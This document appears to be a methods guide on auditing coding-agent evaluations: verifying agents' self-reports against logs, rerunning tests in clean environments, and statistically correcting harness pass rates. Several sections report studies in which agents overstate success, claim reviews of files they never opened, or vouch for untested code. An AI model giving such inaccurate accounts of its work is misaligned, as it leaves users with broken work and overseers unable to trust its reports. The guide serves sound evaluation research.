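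A test command that appears in the log may still have crashed. *EnvPilot* (2026), which describes an agent that sets up software projects, lists useful checks: whether a test command ran, whether it crashed or hung, whether it printed a complete summary, and whether the output contains environment errors. These checks allow ordinary test failures because they judge only the environment. To check a model's claim that the tests passed, the evaluator also has to read the number of failures.

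The order of events matters too. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes an agent that tried to compare its patch for pytest with the original code. It backed up its changes, restored the original files and ran the test command, but the shell stopped on an undefined variable before any test ran. The agent then recovered its patch and completed the comparison on a second attempt. Its reports gave the final results but omitted the failed attempt.

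The omission did little harm, but a script that searched for the word "pytest" would have counted the failed attempt as a test run. Even the successful comparison run tested only the original code, not the patch. A good rule is to accept "the tests pass" only if the relevant tests ran after the last change to the source code.

The log also has to be complete. Some scaffolds let an agent delegate work to subagents and store the subagents' commands in separate files. Smyth and colleagues merged these files with the main log before checking any claims. Without this step, a true statement about delegated work can look fabricated.

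### Rerunning the commands in a clean copy

The next step is to apply the saved patch to a fresh copy of the task environment and run the commands the model listed. *HerAgent* (2026), which describes another set-up agent, explains why the copy must be fresh. During a long session, an agent may set temporary variables, change directories, install packages or enter commands that it never saves, and the software then works only in that session.

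| In the original log | In the clean copy | What it suggests about "I ran the tests and they passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | Tests pass | The claim is true |
| Tests passed | Tests fail | True at the time, but the result depended on something outside the patch, or a test is flaky |
| Tests failed | Tests pass | False, though the code may be correct; look for a flaky test or a fault in the session |
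| No test run | Tests pass | False, though the code may be correct |
| No test run | Tests fail | False, and the code may be wrong too |

The copy should be isolated, with no access to passwords or live services, because the model chose the commands. If the model wrote its own tests and they aren't part of the saved patch, the evaluator has to copy them over, or the rerun will fail just because they are missing.

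The last step is to join the records into a table with one row per run. Each row holds the self-reported verdict, the outcome of the log check, the rerun result, the harness verdict and, if there is one, the reviewer verdict. It is safest to match records by a unique run number, because task names are ambiguous when a model attempts a task several times.

### Reading the disagreements

The joined records give a table of the self-reported verdict against the harness verdict.

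| | Harness passes | Harness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model claims success | Usually correct work, sometimes wrong work that weak tests accept | Wrong code or a harness artefact |
| Model admits failure | Weak tests, or a model that underrates its work | Usually wrong code, sometimes a broken environment |
| Model is unsure | Often a fix that the model could not test | Wrong code, a harness artefact or a broken environment |

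Cases where the model claims success but the harness fails its code are the best place to look for both overclaims and false rejections, though they also include honest mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repaired a plugin and tested it with a simulated client instead of the actual program. The plugin did start in that test, in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should now start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

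In other cases the model is right. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports eight results on Astropy tasks that failed every time on the original container images and passed every time on rebuilt ones. A model that claimed success on those tasks would have looked wrong or right depending on the image. A model that repaired pylint's diagrams could also accurately report that they now showed the type hints, but the harness would still fail it for not naming a function `get_annotation`.

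When a model's verdict on its own code disagrees with the harness result, the evaluator first checks the harness log, as with any failure, and then checks whether the model's log supports its verdict. A reviewer judges the code in the remaining cases. The evaluator should record honesty and correctness separately, because a model that falsely reported running tests may still have written correct code.

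**The model reports failure, but the harness passes its solution.** The reviewer should check whether the task required what the model reported as missing. If it did, the tests are too weak, and other models' passes on the same task should be rechecked. If the reported problem is outside the task, such as a test that was failing before the model started, the pass may be correct. There are usually few enough of these cases to review them all.

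**Both indicate success.** Agreement is some evidence that the code is correct, but the model and the tests can miss the same case. The model's report may also describe a test run that never happened, which the harness can't detect. This group is often the largest, so reviewing a random sample is more practical than reviewing every result.

**Both report failure.** The code is usually wrong. The model's explanation is still worth reading because it may mention a read-only folder or a package that would not install. If the log shows the same problem, the run may have ended in an infrastructure error, and the evaluator's rule for interrupted runs applies.

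### How often models misreport their work

For the largest of these studies of overclaiming, Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, in which agents review a collection of files and write a short report instead of writing code. Three of its five scenarios are reviews of code repositories, and the other two concern mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

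A script compared the log with the files the agent was supposed to read. The test was lenient, since a file counted as opened if a single distinctive line from it appeared in the agent's context. A language model then classified each report's claims about its coverage.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Missed files and said so | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
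| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading, either by omission or by a false claim. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

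These rates shouldn't be applied to code generation. The researchers designed the scenarios to make thorough review laborious, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. In *Low-Cost Assays*, which used small repositories and one-line instructions, agents rarely took a shortcut and reported the job as done, and most of the 14 configurations never did so in 12 runs. Models seem more likely to misreport their work when doing it properly is tedious, which makes long repository tasks a greater concern than short functions.

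Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from real programming sessions, which developers had agreed to record and publish, with the logs of the work that preceded them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57 of those. They call a claim unfaithful if the logs contradict it or don't support it, so their definition is broader than "overclaim".

This is probably the best available estimate for everyday coding work, but it comes from public projects and early users of one logging tool. Claims that the researchers couldn't resolve didn't count as unfaithful, so the true share may be higher. A miscounted list and an invented success also count equally, so the figure doesn't mean that 37% of the work failed.

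To classify the errors, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted these claims into four categories with eleven subtypes.

| Category | Share of claims | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong branch | The full requirement, under the promised conditions |
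| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean", based on one filtered line of a code checker's output | The complete output |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A guess about why audio was silent, stated as the cause | A test that isolates the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new fix reported as "deployed and healthy" while the server ran the old version | The version that the evidence refers to |

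The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories. The largest subtype, with 110 claims, is overstated completeness, where the agent says everything is finished when a required part is missing. In 71 claims, the agent promises behaviour under a condition the code doesn't handle, and in 56 it treats an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing works, as with the plugin.

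A check limited to commands and their output would miss most of these errors. In the wrong-branch case, the agent really had passed 225 tests and pushed its changes. The share of errors missed may be lower outside this sample, though, because users notice a broken feature more easily than a test run that never took place.

The researchers also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the annotated reports and compared its results with those of the same model given a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

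| | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

FaithDetector is good enough to sort reports for a human reader, although it misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. Some of its false alarms come from checking claims too literally. In one case, the agent said that installing a project's packages had created a lock file, as the command normally does, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. It also uses only what is in the log, so it can't tell whether code that passed every recorded test has a hidden bug.

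### Are admissions of failure more reliable?

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build new agents from written requirements or to improve existing ones. It compared 61 final reports with the coding agents' own logs, files and feedback.

| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the builder's record |
|---|---|---|
| Claims completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admits partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

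If the two kinds of report were equally reliable, all nine contradictions would fall among the claims of completion only about 2% of the time. But the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the contradiction rate among admissions runs from zero to about 16%. Part of the difference also arises because a report that claims less contains fewer claims that could be contradicted.

In four of the nine contradicted reports, the builder said that the code worked or that it had checked the code, but the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for the output of a file that differed from every version it had run. The rule about testing after the last change is meant to catch this error. In another report, DeepSeek-V4-Flash said that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

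Wang, Qian and colleagues did not count a report as contradicted merely because the finished agent failed on new cases. Of the 42 reports on agents built from scratch, 23 claimed completion, but only three of those 42 agents scored above 50 out of 100 on new cases. At least 20 of the 23 claims therefore concerned agents that scored 50 or less. The builders' records contradicted only six of the 23, so an evaluator who checked only those records would have missed at least 14 claims of completion for low-scoring agents.

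### How often is a claim of success wrong?

How often a model wrongly reports success depends heavily on the denominator, as the rate of false rejections does. Advani studied false success, where an agent reports success but a program that checks the final database state finds that the task failed. Advani took 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and sorted their closing messages by wording. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

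| Benchmark | Failed runs in which the agent claimed success |
|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 48% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 3% |
| AppWorld, selected agents | 75.8% |

Only the telecom tasks let the simulated customer check the result independently. This may discourage false claims, but Advani warns that with one such domain and 15 false successes, other differences could explain the low rate. The AppWorld figure excludes the agents that always wrote "success" and 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded no status, so it isn't a rate for the whole benchmark. Rates also varied widely by model. On tau2-bench, false success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's.

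All of these percentages are shares of failures. In the tau2-bench data, agents falsely claimed success in 616 runs, or 36% of failures, and 8,146 runs succeeded. If the agents claimed success in every successful run, only 7% of their 8,762 claims were false. That share is low mainly because most runs succeeded, and it would be much higher on a harder benchmark.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. They then showed each patch to a fresh copy of the model that had written it and asked how likely the patch was to be correct. The copy could read the code but not run it.

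| Model | Average estimate | Harness pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Some of this gap may come from the harness. Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro implies a true pass rate about 15 points higher than the recorded one. If the same difference applied here, about 50% of GPT-5.2-Codex's patches would be correct, still far below 73%. The adjustment is rough because Datacurve tested other runs and used a model as its judge.

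For choosing what to review, it matters more whether the estimates are higher for good patches than for bad ones, and they hardly were. Given a random pair of one passing and one failing patch, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the passing one the higher estimate 58% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 55% and Gemini 3 Pro 51%. Guessing would give 50%. Errors in the harness verdicts probably lower these figures somewhat.

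### Choosing what to review

In the example from the opening section, the harness failed 200 of 500 runs, and 40 of those 200 solutions were correct. Suppose the model claimed success on 150 of the failures and admitted failure on the other 50. (It never answered "unsure", to keep the example simple.)

| Invented example: harness failures | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
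| Model claims success | 38 | 112 | 150 | 25.3% |
| Model admits failure | 2 | 48 | 50 | 4% |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |

The model's self-report helps find false rejections. A failure is about six times as likely to be a false rejection when the model claimed success as when it didn't. Reviewing the 150 failures where it claimed success would find 38 of the 40 false rejections.

Using the model's own verdict as a grade would badly inflate the pass rate. Adding the 150 claimed successes to the 300 harness passes would give 450/500, or 90%, when the true rate is 62%. The uncorrected harness figure of 60% is much closer.

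The saving in review time is also modest. A reviewer with time for 60 failures would find about 12 false rejections in a random sample and about 15 in a sample of claimed successes. The improvement is small because the model claims success on three-quarters of its failures. If it claimed success on all of them, its claims would not help the reviewer choose which to check.

A run is more likely to have been falsely rejected if the log supports the model's claims and the listed commands pass in a clean copy. A false rejection is even more likely if the harness log contains an import error, or if several models claim success on the same task and fail the same test.

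Asking the model to look for bugs before it gives its estimate may also help. When Kaddour and colleagues asked the fresh copy to do this, the share of failing patches that it rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the estimates fell more for failing patches than for passing ones, although the difference could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell about equally, so looking for bugs first made the model more cautious without helping it identify the bad patches.

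Advani trained a simple statistical classifier to spot false successes from the text of a run. On tau2-bench, flagging 10% of runs caught 72% of the false successes, but half of the flags were false alarms. Advani recommends the classifier only for choosing which runs people should check. The classifier's training labels came from the benchmark's grader, so one trained on a faulty harness's labels could learn to flag correct work.

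Whatever the method, reviewers need to check some runs from every group, including those that passed the harness. In the example, skipping the admitted failures would miss only two correct solutions, but a real evaluator wouldn't know that without checking a few. If reviewers check a larger share of one group than another, the evaluator has to weight the results when estimating the pass rate.

In comparisons between models, reviewing only the failed runs in which the model claimed success rewards overconfidence. If two models submit identical code, but one always claims success and the other often admits doubt, reviewers will restore more points to the first. The evaluator should therefore sample both claimed successes and admitted failures for every model, and let the self-report affect only a run's chance of review.

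## Estimating the true pass rate from a sample of reviews

Once reviewers have judged a random sample of runs, the evaluator can estimate what fraction of all runs are correct. The calculation is simple, but it requires reviews of both runs that passed the test harness and runs that failed it.

### The stratified estimate

Every correct solution has either passed the harness or failed it, so the true pass rate is the sum of two parts:

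true pass rate = share passed × share of passes that are correct + share failed × share of failures that are correct.

The harness supplies the shares of runs that passed and failed, and the reviewers estimate what share of each group is actually correct. Statisticians call this a stratified estimate because it divides the runs into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately.

In the 500-run example from the opening section, the harness passed 300 runs and failed 200. Suppose reviewers check 60 of the passes and find 54 correct, then check 60 of the failures and find 12 correct:

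0.6 × 54/60 + 0.4 × 12/60 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 62%.

This equals the true rate because the invented samples match their groups exactly. Real samples would usually be off by a few points.

The method is old. *Sample survey theory and methods* credits Jerzy Neyman with laying the foundations of probability sampling in 1934, including the case for stratified random samples. *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements* (Swensen, 1988) applies the same formula to Norwegian labour statistics, with a cheap but unreliable government register in place of the harness and interviews in place of the reviewers. Swensen notes that Tenenbein showed in 1970 that the formula gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable.

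### How precise is it?

Junker (2012), in *Stratified Sampling Examples*, gives the variance that each group contributes:

(share of runs)² × (1 − fraction reviewed) × *p*(1 − *p*) / (number reviewed − 1),

where *p* is the share of the group's reviewed runs that are correct.

| | Harness passes | Harness failures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fraction reviewed | 60/300 = 0.2 | 60/200 = 0.3 |
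| *p* | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Variance | 0.36 × 0.8 × 0.09 / 59 = 0.00044 | 0.16 × 0.7 × 0.16 / 59 = 0.00030 |

The two variances add up to 0.00074, so the standard error is the square root of that, 0.027. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.3 points, on either side of the 62% estimate, from about 57% to 67%.

The term (1 − fraction reviewed) is the finite-population correction. It narrows the interval because only the unreviewed runs have to be estimated. Without it, the margin would be 6.1 points.

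This interval describes these 500 runs only. An estimate of how the model would do on similar tasks must also include the random variation in which tasks and attempts were sampled. If the runs were independent, that would widen the margin to about 6.8 points.

Dividing the reviews between passes and failures helps because the two groups are so different. Junker tests the same idea with urns of coloured balls. When the urns held 10%, 20% and 30% yellow balls, stratifying was slightly worse than drawing from all the urns together, but with 10%, 50% and 90% it cut the margin from 17 points to 14. In the 500-run example, 120 reviews drawn regardless of the harness verdict would give a margin of 7.6 points. Reducing that to 5.3 points without stratifying would take about 195 reviews.

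The formula fails when the reviewer agrees with the harness on every case sampled from a group. If all 60 reviewed passes are correct, it gives that group a variance of zero, although about 5% of the passes could still be wrong. An exact interval for a proportion avoids this.

A corrected figure can be further from the truth than the raw one. The harness rate in the example is off by 2 points, less than the standard error of the corrected estimate (2.7 points). But the evaluator can't know the size of the harness's error before the review. It could have been 10 points, and 120 reviews would have revealed an error that large.

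### Reviewing only passes or only failures

An evaluator who regrades only the passes or only the failures assumes that the test harness graded the other group correctly.

| Review | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 | 62% | 57% to 67% |
| Failures only | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 | 68% | 65% to 71% |
| Passes only | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 | 54% | 50% to 58% |

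The one-sided reviews have narrower intervals, but both intervals exclude the true rate of 62%. More reviews of the same group would only narrow them around the wrong value. According to Evans, Guttman and colleagues, Bross showed in 1954 that correcting the bias requires both error rates.

Even a few reviews of harness failures can help estimate how much false rejections might affect the pass rate. METR counted every harness failure as a rejection in its main analysis, then tested that assumption by applying the 3.7% false-rejection rate from its small check. It used one rate for all five models because it had too few reviewed failures to estimate a rate for each. About 44% of the attempts had failed, so a 3.7% rate adds roughly 1.6 points to the merge rate. A 19% rate, the top of the interval around the 3.7% estimate, would add about 8 points.

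### Correcting with the harness's error rates

There is another way to write the correction. Sensitivity is the share of correct solutions that the harness passes, here 270/310 or 87.1%. Specificity is the share of wrong solutions that it fails, here 160/190 or 84.2%. The harness pass rate is then

sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, named after Rogan and Gladen (1978), who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*:

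true rate = (harness pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

They wanted to know how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. With the harness as the test and a correct solution as the "disease", the example gives

(0.600 + 0.842 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.842 − 1) = 0.442 / 0.713 = 62%.

The formula also shows whether a harness is likely to overstate or understate the pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader overstates low scores and understates high ones. Here the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 55%. A model that is right 30% of the time would score about 37%, because it produces many wrong solutions and the harness accepts some of them. A model that is right 90% of the time would score only 80%.

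Sensitivity and specificity are easy to misestimate from a review. Of the 66 solutions the reviewers found correct, 54 had passed the harness, which suggests a sensitivity of 82%. The same method gives a specificity of 48/54, or 89%. With these values, the formula gives an estimated true pass rate of 69%, which is 7 points too high.

Reviewers checked 30% of the failures but only 20% of the passes, so failures are over-represented in the reviewed sample. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which 75 of 100 patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but only 40 of 400 with normal scans do. Among the biopsied patients, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Scaling each group up to its full size changes these to 57% and 91%.

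The remedy is to divide each count by the fraction of passes or failures reviewed, a technique that *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes for medical tests. Each reviewed pass then counts as five runs and each reviewed failure as three and a third, which restores the original counts of 270, 30, 40 and 160. With counts weighted this way, the Rogan-Gladen formula always gives the same answer as the stratified estimate.

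For a single model with its own reviews, the stratified estimate is simpler and makes this mistake less likely. It can also be more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a larger variance in large samples than prediction-powered inference, which takes the grader's overall score and subtracts the grader's average error in the reviewed sample.

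Suppose a harness with the example's error rates grades a very large evaluation, and reviewers check 120 randomly chosen runs. The Rogan-Gladen formula with the unweighted rates from those runs gives a margin of about 8.7 points, which is no better than ignoring the harness and averaging the reviewers' verdicts. The stratified estimate from the same reviews has a margin of 6.1 points.

### When the error-rate correction breaks down

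Sensitivity and specificity are attractive because an evaluator might be able to reuse them for different models. But the share of failures that are really correct changes with the strength of the model, as the opening section showed. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate can remain valid despite such a change, provided that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct.

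That condition is hard for a test harness to meet. A model that tends to choose the same function names as the human developers will have fewer correct solutions rejected than an equally good model that doesn't. Error rates also differ between benchmarks because the tests differ. If an evaluator borrowed a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% from elsewhere, the example's estimate would be 58.8%, further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%.

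Even suitable rates may be estimated from too few cases. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) correct the HIV prevalence from a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive. The test's specificity came from a separate study with only 32 uninfected women, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data can't rule out a prevalence close to zero.

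The formula sometimes returns an impossible answer. A harness that passes 15.8% of wrong solutions should pass at least about that share of any model's work, even if all of it is wrong. If the recorded rate is 10%, the corrected rate is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected an AI judge's verdicts on recommended films, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Specificity had been estimated from three labelled examples.

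*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. An evaluator who does the same should also report that the original estimate was negative, because a clearly negative estimate suggests that the error rates are wrong for these data.

The corrected figure is also very sensitive to chance variation in the pass rate when the harness barely distinguishes correct solutions from wrong ones. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect harness and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong solutions equally often. In the example it is 0.71. If a harness passed 55% of correct solutions and 45% of wrong ones, J would be 0.1, and a chance variation of 1 point in the pass rate would move the corrected figure by 10 points. When J is 0, the pass rate contains no information about correctness, and the formula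 divides by zero.

### Samples chosen by self-report or failure stage

In the previous section's example, 25.3% of the failures where the model claimed success were actually correct. If reviewers checked only those failures and the evaluator applied that rate to all 200 failures, the estimated pass rate would be 64.1%.

The solution is to treat each category as its own group:

| Group | Share of runs | Share correct | Contribution |
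|---|---|---|---|
| Harness passes | 60% | 90% | 54.0 points |
| Failures, success claimed | 30% | 25.3% | 7.6 points |
| Failures, failure admitted | 10% | 4% | 0.4 points |
| Total | 100% | | 62.0 points |

Reviewers can then check a different number of runs in each group, as long as they check at least a few from every group and choose them at random. The same method works for failure stages, with separate groups for compile errors, timeouts and failed tests.

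Picking individual runs because they look suspicious is harder to correct for. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the share of positive results that are truly positive remains unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked, but not if other information about the patient also affects the choice. For an audit, a practical solution is to list every suspicious run before the review starts and treat the list as a separate group. If reviewers check every run on the list, they know its share of correct runs exactly. The other groups still need random samples.

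### Several runs of the same task

Repeated attempts at the same task, such as the 900 runs in Datacurve's audit, are not independent. Whether this affects the interval depends on how the evaluator drew the sample.

If the 60 reviewed passes are a random sample of all 300 passes, the margin of 5.3 points is still right for these 500 runs. If the evaluator instead chose 12 tasks at random and reviewed five passes from each, the 60 reviews give less information than a random sample of 60 would. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the variance triples (before any finite-population correction), and the interval becomes 1.7 times as wide. With a correlation of 1, the 60 reviews give only as much information as 12 independent reviews.

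Reviewing one pass per task spreads the reviews over more tasks, but it gives passing runs unequal chances of selection. A task's only pass is certain to be reviewed, while each pass has a one-in-five chance if the task has five. The evaluator should therefore weight each reviewed run by its task's number of passes.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks also add uncertainty to any claim about new tasks. If the 500 runs were five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with the same correlation of 0.5, the wider margin of 6.8 points would grow to about 9. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can be more than three times as large once they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

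The cluster bootstrap is a convenient way to calculate such an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used it on comparisons between reviews of 82 scientific papers, where some comparisons involved the same paper. In each of 10,000 repetitions, a program drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and took all the comparisons for each. It also redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect their uncertainty, then recalculated the corrected estimate. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. For a code evaluation, the program would draw tasks instead of papers and keep each task's runs and reviews together.

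### What reviewer error adds

These calculations assume that the reviewers are always right. Suppose reviewers instead reject 5% of correct solutions and accept 5% of wrong ones. In the example, they would judge 86% of the passes correct instead of 90%, and 23% of the failures instead of 20%. The estimate would be 60.8%, only 1.2 points too low, because the errors partly cancel.

Reviewers who err mainly in one direction distort the estimate more. If they reject 10% of correct solutions and never accept a wrong one, the estimate falls to 55.8%. More reviews by the same people won't correct this bias, and the confidence interval doesn't account for it.

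The evaluator can use the patches of known quality mixed into the review to estimate the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity. The Rogan-Gladen formula can then correct the reviewers' acceptance rate in each group before the evaluator combines the groups. METR's division by its 68% baseline is the same formula with specificity set to 1.

A few control patches give only a rough estimate of the error rates, so repeating the calculation with several plausible rates and publishing the range is often more informative. Statisticians have also developed methods for cases where both classifiers make mistakes, including the one in *Interval estimation for a proportion using a double-sampling scheme*. Anyone using these methods has to make assumptions about how the two sets of errors are related and justify them for the evaluation in question.

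Reviewer errors that match the harness verdict are especially hard to detect. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the AI judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls the human labels towards it. Reviewers who can see the harness verdict will probably find fewer of the harness's errors, so the corrected pass rate will be too close to the raw one.

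### Comparing models

If a harness has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, the difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J. A model with 450 correct solutions out of 500 has a true pass rate of 90%, 28 points above the example model's 62%. The harness would record 80% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. The ranking is right, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same effect in clinical trials, where equal misclassification in both groups makes a treatment look less effective than it is.

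If the harness's error rates differ between models, it can show a gap between two models that are equally accurate. Suppose two models are both right 62% of the time, but the harness passes 87.1% of model A's correct solutions and only 80% of model B's, perhaps because B chooses unexpected function names. If the harness accepts the same share of wrong solutions from both, A scores 60% and B scores 55.6%.

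Unequal error rates can also reverse a ranking. If B's true pass rate is 65%, it is 3 points better than A but scores 2.5 points lower, at 57.5%. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 62% for A and 58.5% for B. This widens the false gap because the correction divides the whole difference in scores, including the bias, by J.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. The study compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam-style questions, using another language model as the judge. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points when the judge was Mistral Large.

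| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate reviews for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

PPI++ is a refined version of prediction-powered inference that relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. It was the only method to identify the better model in biology, but its estimate of the lead was three times the true value, which fell outside its 95% interval (6 to 24 points). The Rogan-Gladen estimate with separate rates had an interval from −64 to +53, too wide to be useful.

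The judge's J in biology was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. A harness that runs code should usually do much better, so errors this large are unlikely in code evaluations. But shared error rates can still distort close comparisons. In maths, the judge was moderately good and the difference in J between the models could have been due to chance, yet using shared error rates turned a near tie into an apparently clear win for Qwen.

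Fiedler recommends publishing J for each of the two models, the difference between the two values, and confidence intervals for all three. The safest design is to review each model's passes and failures separately and calculate a stratified estimate for each model. Edwards and colleagues likewise apply the correction within each group when comparing groups, and use common error rates only where they can assume that the errors don't differ between groups.

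### How many reviews are enough?

For a fixed number of reviews, the estimate is most precise when each group's share is proportional to its size times its standard deviation, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In the example, this product is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for passes and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for failures, so an almost equal split is best. If nearly all the passes are correct, more reviews should go to the failures.

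The evaluator won't know these shares in advance, but a small pilot can give rough estimates. Lee and colleagues start with about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then use the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

The numbers below assume the example's error rates and the best split. They are approximate, especially in the top row, where a reviewer might see only two or three wrong passes.

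| 95% margin | Reviews for 500 runs | Reviews for 500 runs, ignoring harness verdicts | Reviews for a very large evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 40 | 75 | 45 |
| ±5 points | 130 | 210 | 180 |
| ±3 points | 245 | 335 | 495 |
| ±2 points | 340 | 410 | 1,110 |

Many teams can review enough runs to get a margin of 5 points, but a margin of 2 points would require reading about two-thirds of the 500 runs. Comparing two models takes more reviews because the difference between their pass rates combines the uncertainty of both estimates. Measuring that difference to within 5 points requires a margin of about 3.5 points for each model, which takes roughly 205 reviews per model.

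## Repairing the harness, re-scoring the models and reporting the results

If an evaluator publishes a corrected pass rate without repairing the harness, the same faults will distort the next evaluation. Repairs need care because they can raise one model's score more than another's and often make new scores incomparable with old ones.

### Choosing a repair

| Confirmed fault | Usual repair | Can the evaluator regrade saved work? |
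|---|---|---|
| Test requires an arbitrary choice | Loosen the test | Yes |
| Prompt omits a requirement worth keeping | Add it to the prompt | No, the model must run again |
| Wrong expected answer, or a misread log | Correct it | Yes |
| Test time limit too short | Raise it | Yes |
| Agent's time or memory limit too low | Raise it for every model | No, the model must run again |
| A package or website has changed | Pin it or remove the dependency | Only if the agent never used it |
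| No answer is clearly right | Drop the task | Yes, by recalculating without it |

When a test doesn't match its prompt, maintainers can change either one. Z.ai published a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that usually added the test's requirements to the instructions. The official repair, version 2.1, more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. *Benchmarks as Software* argues that adding the requirements to the instructions gives away part of the solution, while loosening the test keeps the task as hard as its author intended.

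Dropping hidden requirements is a sensible default, but some are worth keeping. In a task called query-optimize, the tests required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which is reasonable when the task is only to speed up a query. The maintainers kept the requirement and added it to the instructions.

Repairs should also suit every scaffold. In Z.ai's version, five tasks include a note that agents cannot read images directly, which is true of some set-ups and false of others. Version 2.1 has no such notes.

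Dropping a task is the last resort. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, audited the 65 test problems of SciCode, a benchmark of research-level scientific programming. They found 263 defects and repaired all but one, dropping that problem because its description didn't determine a unique answer.

Dropping every suspicious task is quicker but can remove sound ones. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, report that removing the tasks flagged by their auditing tool raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But only 58% of the tool's findings on Terminal-Bench fully matched a fix the maintainers had made. The tool's true precision is probably higher, since the maintainers' list was incomplete, but some of the increase in scores may come from removing tasks that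 were hard but sound.

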